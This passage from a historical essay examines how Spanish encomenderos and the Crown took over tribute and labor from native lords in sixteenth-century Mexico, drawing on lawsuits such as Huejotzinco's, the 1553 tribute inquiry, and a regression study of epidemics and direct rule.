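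The encomendero usually told the tlatoani what he wanted and when. The tlatoani divided the demand among his leading men, who collected from the commoners. Many encomenderos also stationed a Spaniard in the town to press for late deliveries. He took over the Aztec calpixque's work of guarding and forwarding the goods, and people called him the calpisque after that official.

Spain needed the nobles partly because it knew so little about native society, as Romero Galván (2003) argues in *La nobleza indígena en la época colonial. Privilegios económicos*. It still knew little in 1531, when the royal judges in Mexico City wrote to the king, in a letter Gibson quotes, that "we have no information on their government".

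### Huejotzinco's payments, 1529 and 1530

Huejotzinco (now Huejotzingo), a city-state across the volcanoes from Mexico City, is an unusually clear example of how the system worked. It had opposed the Aztecs and sided with Cortés, who kept it as his own encomienda. In 1528 he sailed to Spain to defend his position at court. The Crown had meanwhile created an audiencia, a high court that also governed, with Nuño de Guzmán as its president. Guzmán and two judges, Juan Ortiz de Matienzo and Diego Delgadillo, declared Huejotzinco a royal town and made it supply them too. Cortés returned in 1530 and sued.

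Cortés's lawyers called his former overseers and three men of Huejotzinco, and submitted eight paintings on bark paper in which the town had recorded what it gave. The Library of Congress (1974) printed the case in English in a guide to its Harkness Collection. The file has no witnesses for the judges, so Cortés's side chose everyone who testified in it. One witness, Esteban, said he wanted Cortés to win. He disliked the judges because they had once put his head in the stocks.

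Esteban described how one order was filled. Gibaja, the calpisque who collected for the Crown, told the town's lord, don Juan, that Guzmán and the judges wanted twenty painted cotton cloths, each about nine meters long. The town paid forty small cloaks apiece for seventeen of them and twenty apiece for three poorer ones, 740 in all. Don Juan sent leading men to Mexico City with the cloths, which Matienzo kept. Another witness, Lucas, remembered the price as 37 loads of twenty cloaks, also 740, and the town's painting shows the same number.

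The judges' daily food went through similar hands. An interpreter gave don Juan the order, Esteban and others collected the birds and eggs, and carriers delivered them to the judges' cooks. The three native witnesses disagreed about the amounts:

| What the town gave | Baltasar | Lucas | Esteban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkeys or hens for the judges, per day | 6 | 20 | 7 |
| Quail for the judges, per day | 6 | 12 | 4 |
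| Eggs for the judges, per day | 25 | 80 | 20 |
| Maize for the judges, per week | none | 100 loads | 100 loads |
| Gold ingots for the Crown, in all | 130 | 120 | 130 |
| Cloth for the Crown | 1,400 pieces in all | 1,600 pieces every 120 days | 1,200 pieces |

They agreed most closely on the gold, which the town had delivered only twice. The maize is less clear. One painting shows about 10,400 loads for the two years, and Esteban said that all of it went to the king's officials. Lucas said that the town took 10,320 loads to the judges' houses, and a Spanish note on the back of the painting also lists the judges as the recipients. The two men were probably describing the same maize. Who received it mattered in court, since Cortés could hardly make the judges repay what had gone to the treasury.

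When deliveries fell short, the Spaniards punished the nobles first. Baltasar said they put don Juan and other lords in the stocks over the maize. Alonso Galeote, who had run the town for Cortés, heard from Gibaja that Guzmán's men had tied up the lords for ignoring a summons and marched them toward the capital in hobbles.

Commoners carried the loads. Cortés's lawyers alleged that more than 150 carriers died after a winter night on the Chalco pass. Galeote had heard from a farm overseer that two or three died, and from people in Huejotzinco that thirty or forty did. Lucas walked with the carriers and saw their noses bleed from exhaustion, but he knew of the deaths only from others. Baltasar remembered no deaths. Some men probably died, but no witness gave a number close to the lawyers' figure.

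The largest single demand came when Guzmán left to conquer western Mexico at the end of 1529. The town gave him warriors, numbering 320 according to its painting, 600 according to Esteban and 1,000 according to Lucas. It equipped them with 4,000 metal-tipped darts and 1,600 pairs of sandals. It also made him a war banner of the Virgin Mary in gold leaf, framed with 180 long green feathers. To pay for the gold, the lords sold eight male and twelve female slaves to native merchants. Lucas thought Guzmán had asked for the image, but Esteban said that Gibaja told the lords to give Guzmán whatever they liked and that they chose the banner.

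Some of this spending served the town's own rulers, as Stephanie Wood notes in *Huexotzinco Codex, 1531*. Don Juan's brother, don Tomé, was to march with Guzmán and said he could not go on foot. The town spent 21 small gold ingots on a horse for him.

The audiencia that replaced Guzmán's ordered Matienzo and Delgadillo to pay Cortés a little over 3,000 pesos. He had asked for 6,000 castellanos a year. Accounts of the appeal in Spain conflict. Smarthistory, an art history site, reports that Charles V awarded two-thirds of the tribute to Cortés, while Wood says it went back to the community. The Library of Congress, in *The Huexotzinco Codex*, calls the case the first in which a native group used Western law against an injustice. Smarthistory's version fits the file better, since Cortés brought the suit and the first judgment awarded him the money. Esteban wanted Cortés to win for his town's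 sake, so that the judges would have to pay for what they had taken from Huejotzinco.

### Demands without a fixed limit

Cuernavaca, unlike Huejotzinco, had been an Aztec tribute province, so its case can show what happened where an encomendero took the empire's place. Under the Aztecs the town, then called Cuauhnahuac, sent cloth to Tenochtitlan on a painted schedule. After the conquest it sent cloth to Cortés. In 1529 the king granted Cortés 22 towns and 23,000 vassals, although he had ruled in 1526 that no encomienda should exceed 300 natives.

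For about a decade after the conquest, nothing replaced the Aztec schedules, and most towns had no official tribute amount. An encomendero could demand whatever he thought the tlatoani could deliver, and demand more the next week. The new audiencia began to set amounts town by town in the 1530s, but these still had to be enforced.

In 1531, Cortés's own witnesses swore that he treated the people of Huejotzinco as a father would. In 1544, according to the Library of Congress guide, a royal prosecutor accused Cortés and his stewards of taking more than the assessed tribute and services from Cuernavaca and three neighboring towns. The charges included 36 loads of clothing. Cortés's lawyer replied that the people of Cuernavaca had hidden villages from the assessors, making the official figure too low. The lawsuit continued after Cortés died in 1547, and in 1551 the two sides agreed to divide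 the clothing between his heir and the natives. In a separate case, a judge in 1546 fined Cortés 28,000 to 30,000 pesos for excessive tribute in Oaxaca over some sixteen years, and the family was still appealing in 1552.

The goods changed too. Spaniards wanted gold in ingots, which a town without gold had to buy with cloth or people. Huejotzinco sent the judges fish on days when the Church forbade meat. But most of what the town gave (maize, cloaks, turkeys, chile) would have been familiar to an Aztec steward.

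The greater change was in labor. Huejotzinco's people worked on a water channel in Mexico City, a Dominican monastery and the judges' houses. They supplied the stone, timber and lime and carried them on their backs. Once, when they refused, the authorities jailed four of them for ten days. Three of the eight paintings list food along with adobe bricks and lumber. Smarthistory counts all of this as tribute handed to Spaniards, but Stella Clemence, who catalogued the papers, concluded that the laborers ate some of it themselves. Lucas confirms that they brought their own food.

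The Spaniards had kept the labor turn but dropped the meals that went with it in places like Texcoco. Motolinía, a Franciscan who arrived in 1524, made the same complaint about the rebuilding of the whole capital. He ranked the rebuilding among the ten plagues that had struck Mexico, because the workers had to find the materials and pay the craftsmen, and they went hungry if they brought no food.

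Encomienda towns also sent food and carriers to the early gold mines, where slaves did most of the digging. Gibson describes how Spaniards pressed native lords for gold and, when the lords had no more, took their dependents instead. Spanish law helped them do this by letting them keep people who were already slaves in native society. They could not lawfully enslave free natives, so they had a reason to classify a lord's servants as slaves.

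### Divided lordships and the dispute over continuity

James Lockhart, who worked from documents in Nahuatl, wrote the most influential account of how much of native society survived, *The Nahuas After the Conquest* (1992). He argued that the Spaniards built almost everything they organized in the countryside on the existing altepetl: first the encomiendas, then the parishes and the native town councils. Each altepetl kept its wards, its leading families and its rotation of duties, and for a generation most Nahuas had little direct contact with Spaniards. Gibson had prepared the way for this view. He thought that the conquest had broken the political bonds between the towns, and that the nobles adapted to colonial life most effectively within their own towns.

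*Encomienda, tributos y señores naturales*, a study based largely on native lords' lawsuits and petitions, puts the damage much earlier, arguing that the encomienda began to break up native society because the grants divided old lordships. A ruler might have drawn tribute from a dozen outlying places, and when Cortés gave some of them to another Spaniard, the ruler lost the income and often the use of his land there. The president of the new audiencia, Ramírez de Fuenleal, recognized the problem and recommended giving each encomendero a whole town or province with its subjects, but he also saw that there were too few large provinces for all the Spaniards who expected one. By 1550, according to a friar, Spaniards had carved eleven grants out of the lordship of Meztitlán.

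Lawsuits followed quickly. In 1536 Tlatelolco sued the encomendero of Xaltocan over several hamlets, and in 1537 the lord of Tixtla sued the encomendero of Zumpango over another. The ruler of Tacuba wrote to the king that he had lost eight or nine hamlets. The lords of Xochimilco and Texcoco sent similar complaints in the 1560s.

The two views draw partly on different kinds of town. Cortés received Huejotzinco as a unit. Its maize painting shows ten noble houses that contributed, and the painting of the warriors shows eleven, so the town was still dividing its obligations among its noble houses ten years after the conquest. Tacuba, Texcoco and Xochimilco had ruled over other communities, and Cortés could reward several men by splitting up their domains.

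Some of the claims in the lords' petitions are also doubtful. Tacuba wanted back several places, including Azcapotzalco, which had its own dynasty and had dominated the whole valley before 1428. In the valley of Toluca, Atenco and other towns refused to pay Toluca or accept it as their head, and fought it in court for the rest of the century. *Encomienda, tributos y señores naturales* traces Toluca's troubles to the fall of the Mexica, who had held the district together. The towns that stopped paying Toluca may have thought they were regaining their independence.

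Lockhart's case is the stronger one for the ordinary altepetl before 1550. But the tribute could change even when the same people collected it. Don Juan of Huejotzinco, for example, still had the same leading men around him, but he now had to supply turkeys to two judges every day.

### Isabel Moctezuma

Tacuba's ruler had another grievance. Tacuba, or Tlacopan, had been one of the empire's three capitals, and its encomendera was a daughter of Moctezuma. Cortés granted her Tacuba in perpetuity on 27 June 1526, according to *Doña Isabel Moctezuma, Tecuichpotzin (1509-1551)* (Revista de la Universidad de México, 1994). Ordinary encomenderos sought perpetual grants for decades and mostly failed.

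She was born Tecuichpochtzin and took the name Isabel at baptism. The grant was her dowry, and she married a Spaniard, Alonso de Grado, the same day. He died within a year, and Cortés took her into his house, where she became pregnant by him. Their daughter was born in 1528. The New-York Historical Society notes that nobody can know whether she consented, and that her fortune depended on the forced labor of other natives. She later married two more Spaniards, the second being Juan Cano.

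A native encomendera was therefore much like a Spanish one for Tacuba's farmers. She and her family stood between Tacuba's tlatoani, don Antonio Cortés, and the king. In 1561 don Antonio and his council asked to pay tribute to the Crown as well as to Cano, whom they were then serving. The next year he and the rulers of Mexico City and Texcoco objected in a letter that such an important place belonged to a private person, and they asked the king to take it over.

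Isabel and Cano wanted more than Tacuba, and in 1546 he began a suit in her name for all the lands, buildings and valuables she should have inherited from her parents and grandparents. As Kalyuta (2009) recounts in *La casa y propiedad de un señor mexica*, Spanish law treated a woman as a permanent minor, so a husband had to speak for her. The court put 39 questions to 29 witnesses between 1548 and 1553. The first group of questions was meant to prove that her parents were lawfully married and that her only full brother was dead. Others listed Moctezuma's private estates and the lands her mother had brought as a dowry. One concerned her claim to the residence of the viceroy and the audiencia, which stood on the site of Moctezuma's palaces. The last three were about how kindly Moctezuma had received Cortés.

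Cano's case was clever because it did not challenge the conquest. He presented Moctezuma as a friendly king whose private property should not have changed hands with his empire. But the argument depended on a distinction between a ruler's own land and the land of his office, which fit Spanish law better than Aztec practice, and Kalyuta finds terms in the text that were foreign to Nahua thinking. Cano also said that Isabel had been married to the last Aztec rulers, and Revista Universitaria (2021) reports a suggestion that he invented those marriages to strengthen her claim. The audiencia's 1556 verdict did not satisfy the family. In the 1560s, years after Isabel's death, her heirs were still asking the Council of the Indies, the king's highest court for American affairs, to review the whole case.

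Other children of Moctezuma also did well. Cortés gave Ecatepec to Isabel's half-sister Leonor in 1527, and their half-brother Pedro claimed the lordship of Tula through his mother. Pedro's descendants moved to Spain, married into the nobility and became counts of Moctezuma. A man who had married into the family became viceroy of New Spain in 1696, according to the historian Donald Chipman. Gibson calls the family's rise untypical and not really a Mexican solution, since these Moctezumas prospered as Spanish aristocrats. Most native lords were trying to keep a town's obedience, some fields and a few servants.

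### Tlaxcala and the governors of Mexico City

Among communities, Cortés's old ally Tlaxcala did best. It had sheltered him after he fled Tenochtitlan. The Crown kept it out of private encomiendas. In 1535 the Crown promised never to give Tlaxcala away and granted it a coat of arms. Tlaxcala ran its affairs through a native council and repeatedly sent delegations to Spain to defend its position.

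Tlaxcala's regular tribute was light, at 8,000 fanegas of maize a year, or about 440,000 liters. In the early 1560s a court interpreter put the number of tributaries, the adults liable to pay, at more than 100,000. He was testifying for a judge who wanted to raise native tribute, so he had reason to exaggerate. But even if the true number was only half that, each tributary owed less than ten liters of maize a year on average. Despite its coat of arms, Tlaxcala also had to send men to build Puebla, the Spanish city founded nearby in 1531.

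Huejotzinco had also been an ally, but it came under Cortés, then Guzmán's judges, then another encomendero. In 1560 its leaders wrote to the king that they had always been loyal and that their tribute had risen more than sevenfold. The Crown rewarded Tlaxcala because it could not have done without the alliance and because the Tlaxcalans kept reminding the king of it. Huejotzinco, a smaller ally, had much less to bargain with.

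In Mexico City the Spaniards chose the native rulers. Cortés hanged Cuauhtémoc, the last independent emperor, in 1525 and replaced him with a former high official of the empire, who soon died on a Spanish expedition. His successor died on Guzmán's campaign in the west. About 1538 the first viceroy, Antonio de Mendoza, restored the old dynasty by appointing Diego de Alvarado Huanitzin, a nephew of Moctezuma, to govern the city's natives.

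His title was *gobernador*. Mendoza was introducing this office and elected town councils in native towns generally, and many caciques became governors of their own people. Gibson thinks the salary was too small to tempt them. They wanted the post because the governor collected the tribute, and a cacique could not safely leave that to someone else. Officials also let the governor keep some of the "tribute leftovers", the amount remaining after the Spaniards had received their share.

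A lord had to be a Christian to keep his position. In 1539 the bishop of Mexico tried don Carlos, a noble from the ruling house of Texcoco, over a hidden shrine with images of the old gods. The authorities burned him in the main square in front of the viceroy and a large crowd of natives.

### How few lords gained, and what commoners owed

Romero Galván lists what the Crown could give a native noble: land, an income, exemption from tribute, an office, a coat of arms, schooling, and permission to dress like a Spaniard, carry weapons and ride a horse. Very few nobles had all of these privileges. The Crown chose allies, people of influence and men who could run a district to receive them. It gave encomiendas to only a handful of native nobles. In his register of encomenderos in New Spain from 1521 to 1555, Robert Himmerich y Valencia counted 506, nearly all Spaniards.

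Royal favor also did less for native nobles in Mexico than in Spain. Cortés took about forty of them to Spain in 1528, and Charles V gave them silk sashes, velvet shoes and written privileges. One of them told the king in 1532 that he had letters granting him two of his father's towns but that nobody in Mexico would enforce them. In 1570 a group of lords wrote to Philip II that "the royal cedulas favor us but they are not obeyed here" (Gibson's translation). A noble who went to Spain to plead for his land also risked having it taken while he was away.

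Most nobles lost land. The conquerors immediately took the palaces of the capital's lords as building lots. Elsewhere, a noble could keep fields if he proved that his family had owned them before the conquest, but no family could make that claim to land that had supported temples, judges and armies, and Spaniards took most of it. In 1537 the leading men of Tlatelolco protested that Spaniards were about to occupy fields attached to their ruler's office. Citing the Moctezumas as evidence that law protected the conquered, as at least one writer on AI has done, leaves out most of the nobility and everyone below it.

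Commoners, who had no title to plead, still supported their own lord in addition to paying the encomendero or the king. At Teozacualco, in Oaxaca, a surviving assessment required them to plant maize, beans and chile once a year for their cacique, don Felipe, using seed he provided, and to pick the fruit in his orchards. Commoners also built churches. Local lords promised the land and labor for these, and sometimes sent thousands of workers whom the Spaniards described as volunteers.

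In his 1535 instructions to Mendoza, the king complained that some caciques took goods and services to which they had no right, and that commoners were left too poor to pay the Crown. Other Spaniards reported that when the audiencia lowered the tribute a town owed its encomendero, the cacique often went on collecting the old amount and kept the difference. Many of these reports came from encomenderos, who disliked the reductions. But inspectors found the same thing in Coyoacán, near the capital, where the native governor took 336 small cloaks in 1552 instead of the 200 he was allowed.

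In February 1549 the Crown ordered communities to stop paying tribute in labor. The Crown aimed the order at encomenderos, who stood to lose their household servants and field hands. It also threatened the native lords, because land was of little use to either group without people to work it.

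## Mexico, 1550 to 1620: the Crown takes over tribute and labor

When the Crown banned tribute in labor in 1549, it still did not know what Mexican towns had paid before the conquest, or how much of their current payments should go to their own lords. On 20 December 1553 Prince Philip, acting for his father Charles V, signed an order in Valladolid sending a long list of questions to the audiencias of the Indies. He told the judges to question old natives under oath, look for tribute paintings, and consult friars who knew the languages.

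Philip asked what people had paid and its value in gold pesos, which lords they had paid, at what times of year, and whether they had paid per person or for the land they worked. He also asked which lords had inherited their positions, what powers they still had, and how their rule benefited their subjects. The other questions were about the tribute that Spaniards had imposed and whether natives could also bear a church tithe. The historian Andrés Lira notes in *Orden político y equidad tributaria* that the Crown had been sending out many of these questions separately for years.

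### The replies of 1554

In Mexico City the viceroy, Luis de Velasco, and one of the judges questioned six men from Tlatelolco in front of a tribute painting. The six gave nearly identical answers, and the clerks did not write out what seven more witnesses from nearby places said. The six said that prices had quadrupled, and on that basis they valued Moctezuma's tribute at 1,962,450 pesos. They also said that very few lords now held office by descent. Most of the others, they said, were men of low birth whom townspeople had elected and the viceroys had confirmed based on false reports.

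Nicolás de Witte, an Augustinian friar, wrote from Meztitlán, a mountain lordship that the Aztecs had never conquered. He said the lords there had taken what they needed when they needed it, with no fixed amounts or dates. He wept when he saw the highest of them going out with a digging stick to work his own field. By Witte's account, the lords' wealth had been in slaves, whom the Spaniards had since taken from them, so at least part of the loss he mourned may have come from slaves being freed.

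The Augustinians of New Spain also sent a joint reply, which Pedro Carrasco published with other reports on tribute in *Relaciones sobre la organización social indígena en el siglo XVI*. The friars recalled that in the first years, before there were any assessments, carriers had left for the mines in groups of four hundred or more, traveled forty or fifty leagues (over 200 kilometers) with supplies, and lived on grass on the way home. They had no doubt that one town now gave more in money than three gold-paying towns had given before.

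### Zorita's case

Alonso de Zorita wrote the most detailed answer, years late. In *Relación de los señores de la Nueva España*, he explains that he was a judge in Central America when the order arrived there, and that the court had already replied by the time he moved to Mexico in 1556. He served in Mexico for ten years and wrote his answer after retiring to Spain.

Zorita held that nobody had paid tribute by the head before the conquest. A ruler told each town and each craft what to deliver, and the people divided it among themselves. Farmers worked a common field, and craftsmen gave things they made. People did household service once or twice a year. After a bad harvest or an epidemic, the ruler canceled the year's tribute and sometimes sent seed. Zorita thought that all this had cost each person at most three or four reales a year (eight reales made a peso), and that one tributary under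 Spanish rule paid more than six tributaries had paid before.

The sixfold increase is hard to accept as a measure of goods or work. If prices had quadrupled, a town that delivered the same cloaks in 1554 as in 1518 would have seemed to pay four times as much. By the time Zorita left Mexico, the Crown was moving to a standard charge of eight reales and some maize, perhaps three times the old burden by his own figures. He may also have counted labor and illegal demands, which could explain the difference.

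His low figure for the old tribute might still be right. If the empire had about twenty million people, which is the high estimate, the Tlatelolco witnesses' total works out to three or four reales a household, assuming pesos of eight reales. If it had about five million, each household would have paid four times as much.

None of these replies came from the commoners who paid. The Tlatelolco witnesses were leading men, and men of their rank were losing offices to commoners. The friars relied on native lords to fill their churches, and the Augustinians wanted part of the tribute for themselves. Lira thinks Zorita idealized the past. Zorita had lost the argument over tribute in Mexico and felt the king had never rewarded him. He also borrowed so much from Franciscan writings that Carrasco found it hard to tell his words from Motolinía's. The most convincing testimony came from the Augustinians,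 who admitted that the lords, their own allies, had gone on collecting what they needed in addition to the Spanish tribute, so that commoners carried "an extra load on top of the load".

### From town quotas to a charge per head

The Augustinians blamed this double burden on the audiencia's assessments of what each town owed. The assessors had considered what suited the encomendero, such as gold, servants or food for his slaves, and had left out what the town owed its own lord. They seldom consulted the townspeople, and sometimes used threats to get their consent. In a few places officials also fixed the lord's share, and in 1554 Motolinía and another Franciscan, Diego de Olarte, recommended doing so everywhere. Lords would then receive a set allowance, where some had once asked for new cloaks whenever they held a feast.

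The Augustinians proposed a single annual payment of one peso from each married man. The lord would get part of the money, the church and its ministers another part, and the encomendero or the king the rest.

The Crown soon adopted a similar rate for its own reasons. González Reyes and Pacheco Régules (2022), in *Un nuevo testimonio documental sobre el intercambio cultural en el siglo XVI*, trace the change to falling royal revenue after the epidemic of 1545 to 1548. In 1561 the treasury official Hortuño de Ibarra listed towns that could pay more, including the native communities of Mexico City, which gave only labor on public works. Jerónimo de Valderrama arrived in 1563 to inspect the colony's finances, and his visit led to a standard charge of one peso and half a fanega of maize (about 27 liters) for a married tributary, and half that for a widow or widower.

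Valderrama also looked for people missing from the tribute rolls. He found nobles, town officials, church singers, nobles' servants, the old and the sick, and a great many tenants on nobles' land. In 1572 Philip, by then king, limited the exemption from tribute to caciques and their eldest sons, and to old, sick, blind or disabled people who could prove they were poor. In 1578 he made people aged 18 to 50 liable, while Viceroy Toledo was carrying out a similar reform in Peru. Until then collectors had set their own age limits, and in some towns they had even counted nursing infants.

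The tenants mattered most to the lords. Before the conquest a tenant, or mayeque, worked a plot for the noble who owned his land and gave him firewood, water and service. He did this instead of paying tribute to the ruler, to whom he owed only help in war or an emergency. Once officials put him on the tribute roll, he owed the king or an encomendero a peso like everyone else, and had less left for his landlord. Zorita explains that nobles lost disputes over tenants because officials presumed that everyone owed the king tribute, and made anyone who claimed otherwise prove it in court. The nobles did not know what to ask for or whom to ask, and many could not afford a lawsuit. Some tenants also declared that the land had always been theirs, and won. Zorita considered this robbery, but it may have been the greatest benefit a tenant got from Spanish rule.

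Under a fixed town quota, the survivors of an epidemic owed the dead people's share until officials revised the figure. Under the new charge per head, each new count of a shrinking population reduced the income of the king or the encomendero, so the Crown had a reason to keep exemptions few.

### The account book of Teocaltitlan

Native officials still did the counting. Teocaltitlan was a ward of San Pablo Teopan, one of the four quarters of Tenochtitlan, and in 1574 its people kept a tribute book of 29 leaves. A native painter drew a sign for each taxpayer's name, as painters had done before the conquest. The signs have notes beside them in Nahuatl and Spanish, and three more columns show what each person paid in April, August and December.

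González Reyes and Pacheco Régules count 214 tributaries. Of these, 128 were married and paid in full, and 86 were widows or widowers. The book separates people born in the ward from newcomers, and has a separate page for seven who had died. Most of the married tributaries paid four tomines in April, four in August and three in December (a tomín was worth one real). The total of eleven tomines is three more than a peso, and the extra may have replaced the maize. One widow, María Xoco, paid twelve tomines, more than any married man. Two people have crosses beside their names and no payments, and González Reyes and Pacheco Régules suspect that the two were exempt nobles.

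A steward of Moctezuma's would have understood the three installments, the name signs and the ward, but the tax would have surprised him. Tenochtitlan's people had fought for the empire and worked on its temples, but no tribute schedule covered them. In March 1574 the city's native council reminded the king that the people had always been free of tribute, and asked for relief from the same charges that the ward's painter was recording that year.

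The form of the count had also changed. In the 1540s, native painters east of the capital still drew whole households, with their members and fields, and each household had shared the work of producing the tribute. The Teocaltitlan book shows each taxpayer alone, although many must have headed households of several people.

### Drafted workers

After the ban of 1549, the colony's farms, mines and building sites still needed workers. Officials first called for volunteers at a small wage. Too few came, according to the World History Encyclopedia, so the colonial government turned to compulsory quotas at a fixed wage, a system known as repartimiento. Sander Spanoghe's *Los salarios dentro del sistema del repartimiento forzoso* describes it as the main way of recruiting native workers in the Valley of Mexico from about 1550 to 1632.

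Velasco started the labor draft, and Martín Enríquez, viceroy from 1568 to 1580, put it fully in place. Officials worked from each town's list of tributaries. The town's native officers gathered the men whose turn it was and handed them to a Spanish judge, who assigned them to employers. Until the Crown ended the agricultural draft in 1632, most of the men probably went to farms.

The method resembled the old rulers' coatequitl, and historians use the same word for the colonial draft. But a Spanish official now decided where the men went, and he could send them to grow wheat for a private farmer. Encomenderos lost their advantage over other Spaniards, since a settler with no grant could apply for workers too. The lords lost more, because a native governor still had to find the men and record who turned up, but those men no longer planted his fields.

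Zorita opposed compulsory labor and wanted natives to hire themselves out by choice, close to home, with proper treatment and prompt pay. Valderrama favored compulsion, and his side won. The labor draft then continued for decades while the number of workers fell. In western Mexico, the native officers of two towns told a Spanish magistrate that they had sent their men as ordered, but that very few people were left in their districts.

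### How lords became removable officials

Zorita thought that the hereditary lords who became governors under Viceroy Mendoza had unknowingly put their positions at risk, because they had held power by birth and now held it only with the viceroy's permission. If a governor exceeded his powers, or a rival accused him of it, officials dismissed him and could replace him with a commoner. He no longer had a separate title as lord, so he lost that status along with the office.

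During his inspection tours, Zorita met lords who resigned in front of him and could not be talked out of it. They said their own commoners took them to court, travelers demanded food and mistreated them, and royal officials and encomenderos had them arrested when tribute was late. Being the intermediary had once made lords rich, but by the 1560s a governor could be jailed for a tribute shortfall caused by an epidemic.

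The new councils also weakened the lords through each town's alcaldes, magistrates who served for a year and needed the viceroy's confirmation. Zorita complained that commoners became tyrants once they held the staff of office, and that the yearly trips to the capital for confirmation only enriched the viceroy's clerks. Motolinía and Olarte had already observed in 1554 that hereditary lords no longer took part in justice, though their people still revered and served them. The Tlatelolco witnesses hated the change but said that the natives of each town had themselves elected these upstarts, so some townspeople evidently preferred an official they could replace.

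In 1574 the council that certified the Teocaltitlan accounts had a governor, two alcaldes, nine councillors, three stewards and a notary, along with ward officers with a Nahuatl title. The governor, Antonio Valeriano, was a Latin scholar from Azcapotzalco. He had married a daughter of the earlier governor Huanitzin but was not born into the old dynasty. Council members drew salaries from the community chest. The Crown had kept native government and the practice of collecting tribute by ward, but had made the native officers much easier to replace.

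The lords lost their land in several ways. An undated report that Carrasco printed alongside the Augustinian one describes stewards who kept the fields they had managed when their masters died in the epidemics. Spaniards bought other land from people who did not own it. They also grazed twenty or thirty thousand sheep on ranches with room for six thousand, and their cattle emptied two or three villages near Texcoco. Zorita exaggerated when he wrote that all the lords were now so poor that they had nothing to eat. The 1572 order exempted caciques, which would have made no sense if none had anything left to protect.

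### Why the Crown could replace the encomenderos

The Crown was replacing the encomenderos above the native governors with corregidores, its own salaried officials. When an encomienda came back to the Crown, officials could grant it to another Spaniard or keep it and send a corregidor, and they increasingly kept it. The Crown had first tried to restrict the encomienda in 1523 and had retreated in the 1540s after encomenderos in Peru rebelled, but by 1600 the institution had lost most of its importance around Mexico City.

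Garfias and Sellars explain the timing by the danger of revolt, which had made encomenderos worth their share of the tribute because they kept order. The king could expect more revenue in the long run if he dismissed an encomendero, but the encomendero might rebel, and so might commoners who saw that nobody was guarding the district. Garfias and Sellars (2023) argue more generally in *How State Building Backfires* that a government that centralizes can alienate the people who keep order for it.

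Epidemics changed this calculation. By common estimates, central Mexico lost about 90 percent of its native people in the century after the conquest. The survivors had more land each and fewer ways to organize, so the king had less need of an encomendero's militia. Tribute fell with the number of tributaries, so the encomendero had less reason to fight and less money to do it. He might also have better opportunities elsewhere. The shrinking native population could no longer feed Mexico City, and many former encomenderos turned to farming land that the dead had left empty, or to mining.

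If the theory is right, the Crown should have taken over sooner where more people died. To test it, Garfias and Sellars used Peter Gerhard's guides to the historical geography of Mexico, which give population figures and the history of individual encomiendas for each district. They recorded the native population around 1550, 1570, 1600 and 1645, along with the share of the district's encomiendas that the Crown had taken over by each date. In the 2017 version of their study they then estimated

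share under direct rule = β × ln(population) + district effect + year effect + controls.

This is a difference-in-differences design. Suppose one district lost 80 percent of its people between 1550 and 1600 and another lost 40 percent, while the Crown's share of encomiendas rose in both. The year effect removes the rise common to all districts, and the district effect removes permanent differences such as climate or distance from the capital. This leaves the extra rise in the harder-hit district. If population loss helped the Crown, β should be negative.

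It was, but the method assumes that both districts would have moved toward direct rule at the same pace if equal shares of their people had died. That might be false, because a brutal encomendero, for instance, could both kill people and hold on to his grant. Garfias and Sellars therefore looked for a cause of death that varied across districts and affected the encomienda only through the deaths.

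Garfias and Sellars used the weather before outbreaks of cocoliztli, an epidemic disease that may have come from rodents. In their account, drought crowded rodents around the remaining food and water, where they infected one another. When the rains returned, the rodents multiplied and spread into fields and houses. Tree-ring widths show how dry each year was, so Garfias and Sellars could measure how sharply each district swung from drought to rain just before an outbreak. They used only the part of the population loss that these swings predicted. Scientists still disagree about what cocoliztli was, and some suspect salmonella, but the test requires only a link between the weather and the deaths, and districts with bigger swings did lose more people.

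| With full controls | Difference-in-differences | Tree-ring instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Districts | 137 | 114 |
| Observations | 319 | 296 |
| Estimate of β | −0.095 | −0.33 |
| Standard error | 0.051 | 0.13 |
| Rise in direct rule after a typical large loss | 8.4 points | 29 points |

The loss in the last row is one standard deviation within a district, a fall of about 60 percent. On average the Crown held half of the encomiendas, so a rise of 29 percentage points is very large and one of 8.4 is modest. Garfias and Sellars give several reasons why the first method might understate the effect. The population figures are rough, which pulls such estimates toward zero, and cocoliztli killed many healthy young adults, the people most likely to rebel. The tree-ring estimate is also imprecise. Its standard error allows for a range of about 7 to 53 points, so the two results do not really conflict.

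The instrument also has a weakness, because a severe drought could ruin harvests and push an encomendero into giving up his grant even if nobody fell ill. Garfias and Sellars control for each district's average climate and its variability, which reduces this problem but does not fully remove it.

Their evidence on revolt is weaker than that on population. They had no count of revolts, so they assumed that people could organize more easily in districts with fewer languages and towns. Population loss did have a larger effect in those districts, but only some of the estimates are statistically distinguishable from zero, and the count of towns dates from 1786. The effect also looks larger where there were mines, but that difference is not statistically certain either. The results would look much the same if the Crown had never worried about revolt and encomenderos had stopped defending grants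 that brought in little.

Garfias and Sellars also measure only which Spaniard held the highest authority in each district, so they count one as fully under direct rule in 1600 even though it still had its native governor.

### Why Yucatán kept the encomienda

In Yucatán the encomienda lasted well into the eighteenth century. When a grant returned to the Crown, officials quickly gave it to another Spaniard. The Maya population stayed comparatively dense and attached to its villages, so tribute remained worth collecting. Revolt also remained a danger. The Spaniards had not gained a firm hold on the peninsula until the mid-1540s, because there was no single Maya ruler to defeat, and nearly everyone spoke forms of one language.

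Yucatán also had poor soil and few precious metals, and it lay far from the main trade routes. An encomendero near Mexico City could give up his tribute and grow wheat for the capital, but one in Yucatán had no comparable business to turn to. The Crown wanted Spaniards to live there to hold the territory, and it had little besides native tribute and labor to attract them.

The case fits the theory well, but all the causes were present at once, so it cannot show which mattered most. The tree-ring test does not help because the southeast lacks usable tree rings. Nuevo León and Saltillo, on the northern frontier, offer a partial comparison. They had few people and no settled tribute to collect, and the encomienda there was largely a way of seizing workers. It still survived for a long time in places where the Crown was weak, natives kept resisting, and Spaniards had few other ways to make money.

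## Peru, 1532 to 1569: Inca labor, lords and roads under the encomienda

The encomienda had the same legal terms in Peru as in Mexico, but for most of a generation nobody could enforce them. The conquerors of Peru went to war with one another in 1537 and killed the king's first viceroy in 1546, and some of them rebelled again in 1553. The average encomienda in 1550 had 673 tributaries. Its holder lived in a Spanish town, often several days' journey away. He hired a steward, who might take a fifth of the profits, but neither of them knew which households owed labor.

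Inca officials had supervised that work in each province. *De los tambos incas a las tambarrías coloniales* (Chacaltana Cortez 2016) suggests that those who ran the way stations went home when the empire collapsed. The kurakas and their khipu keepers stayed.

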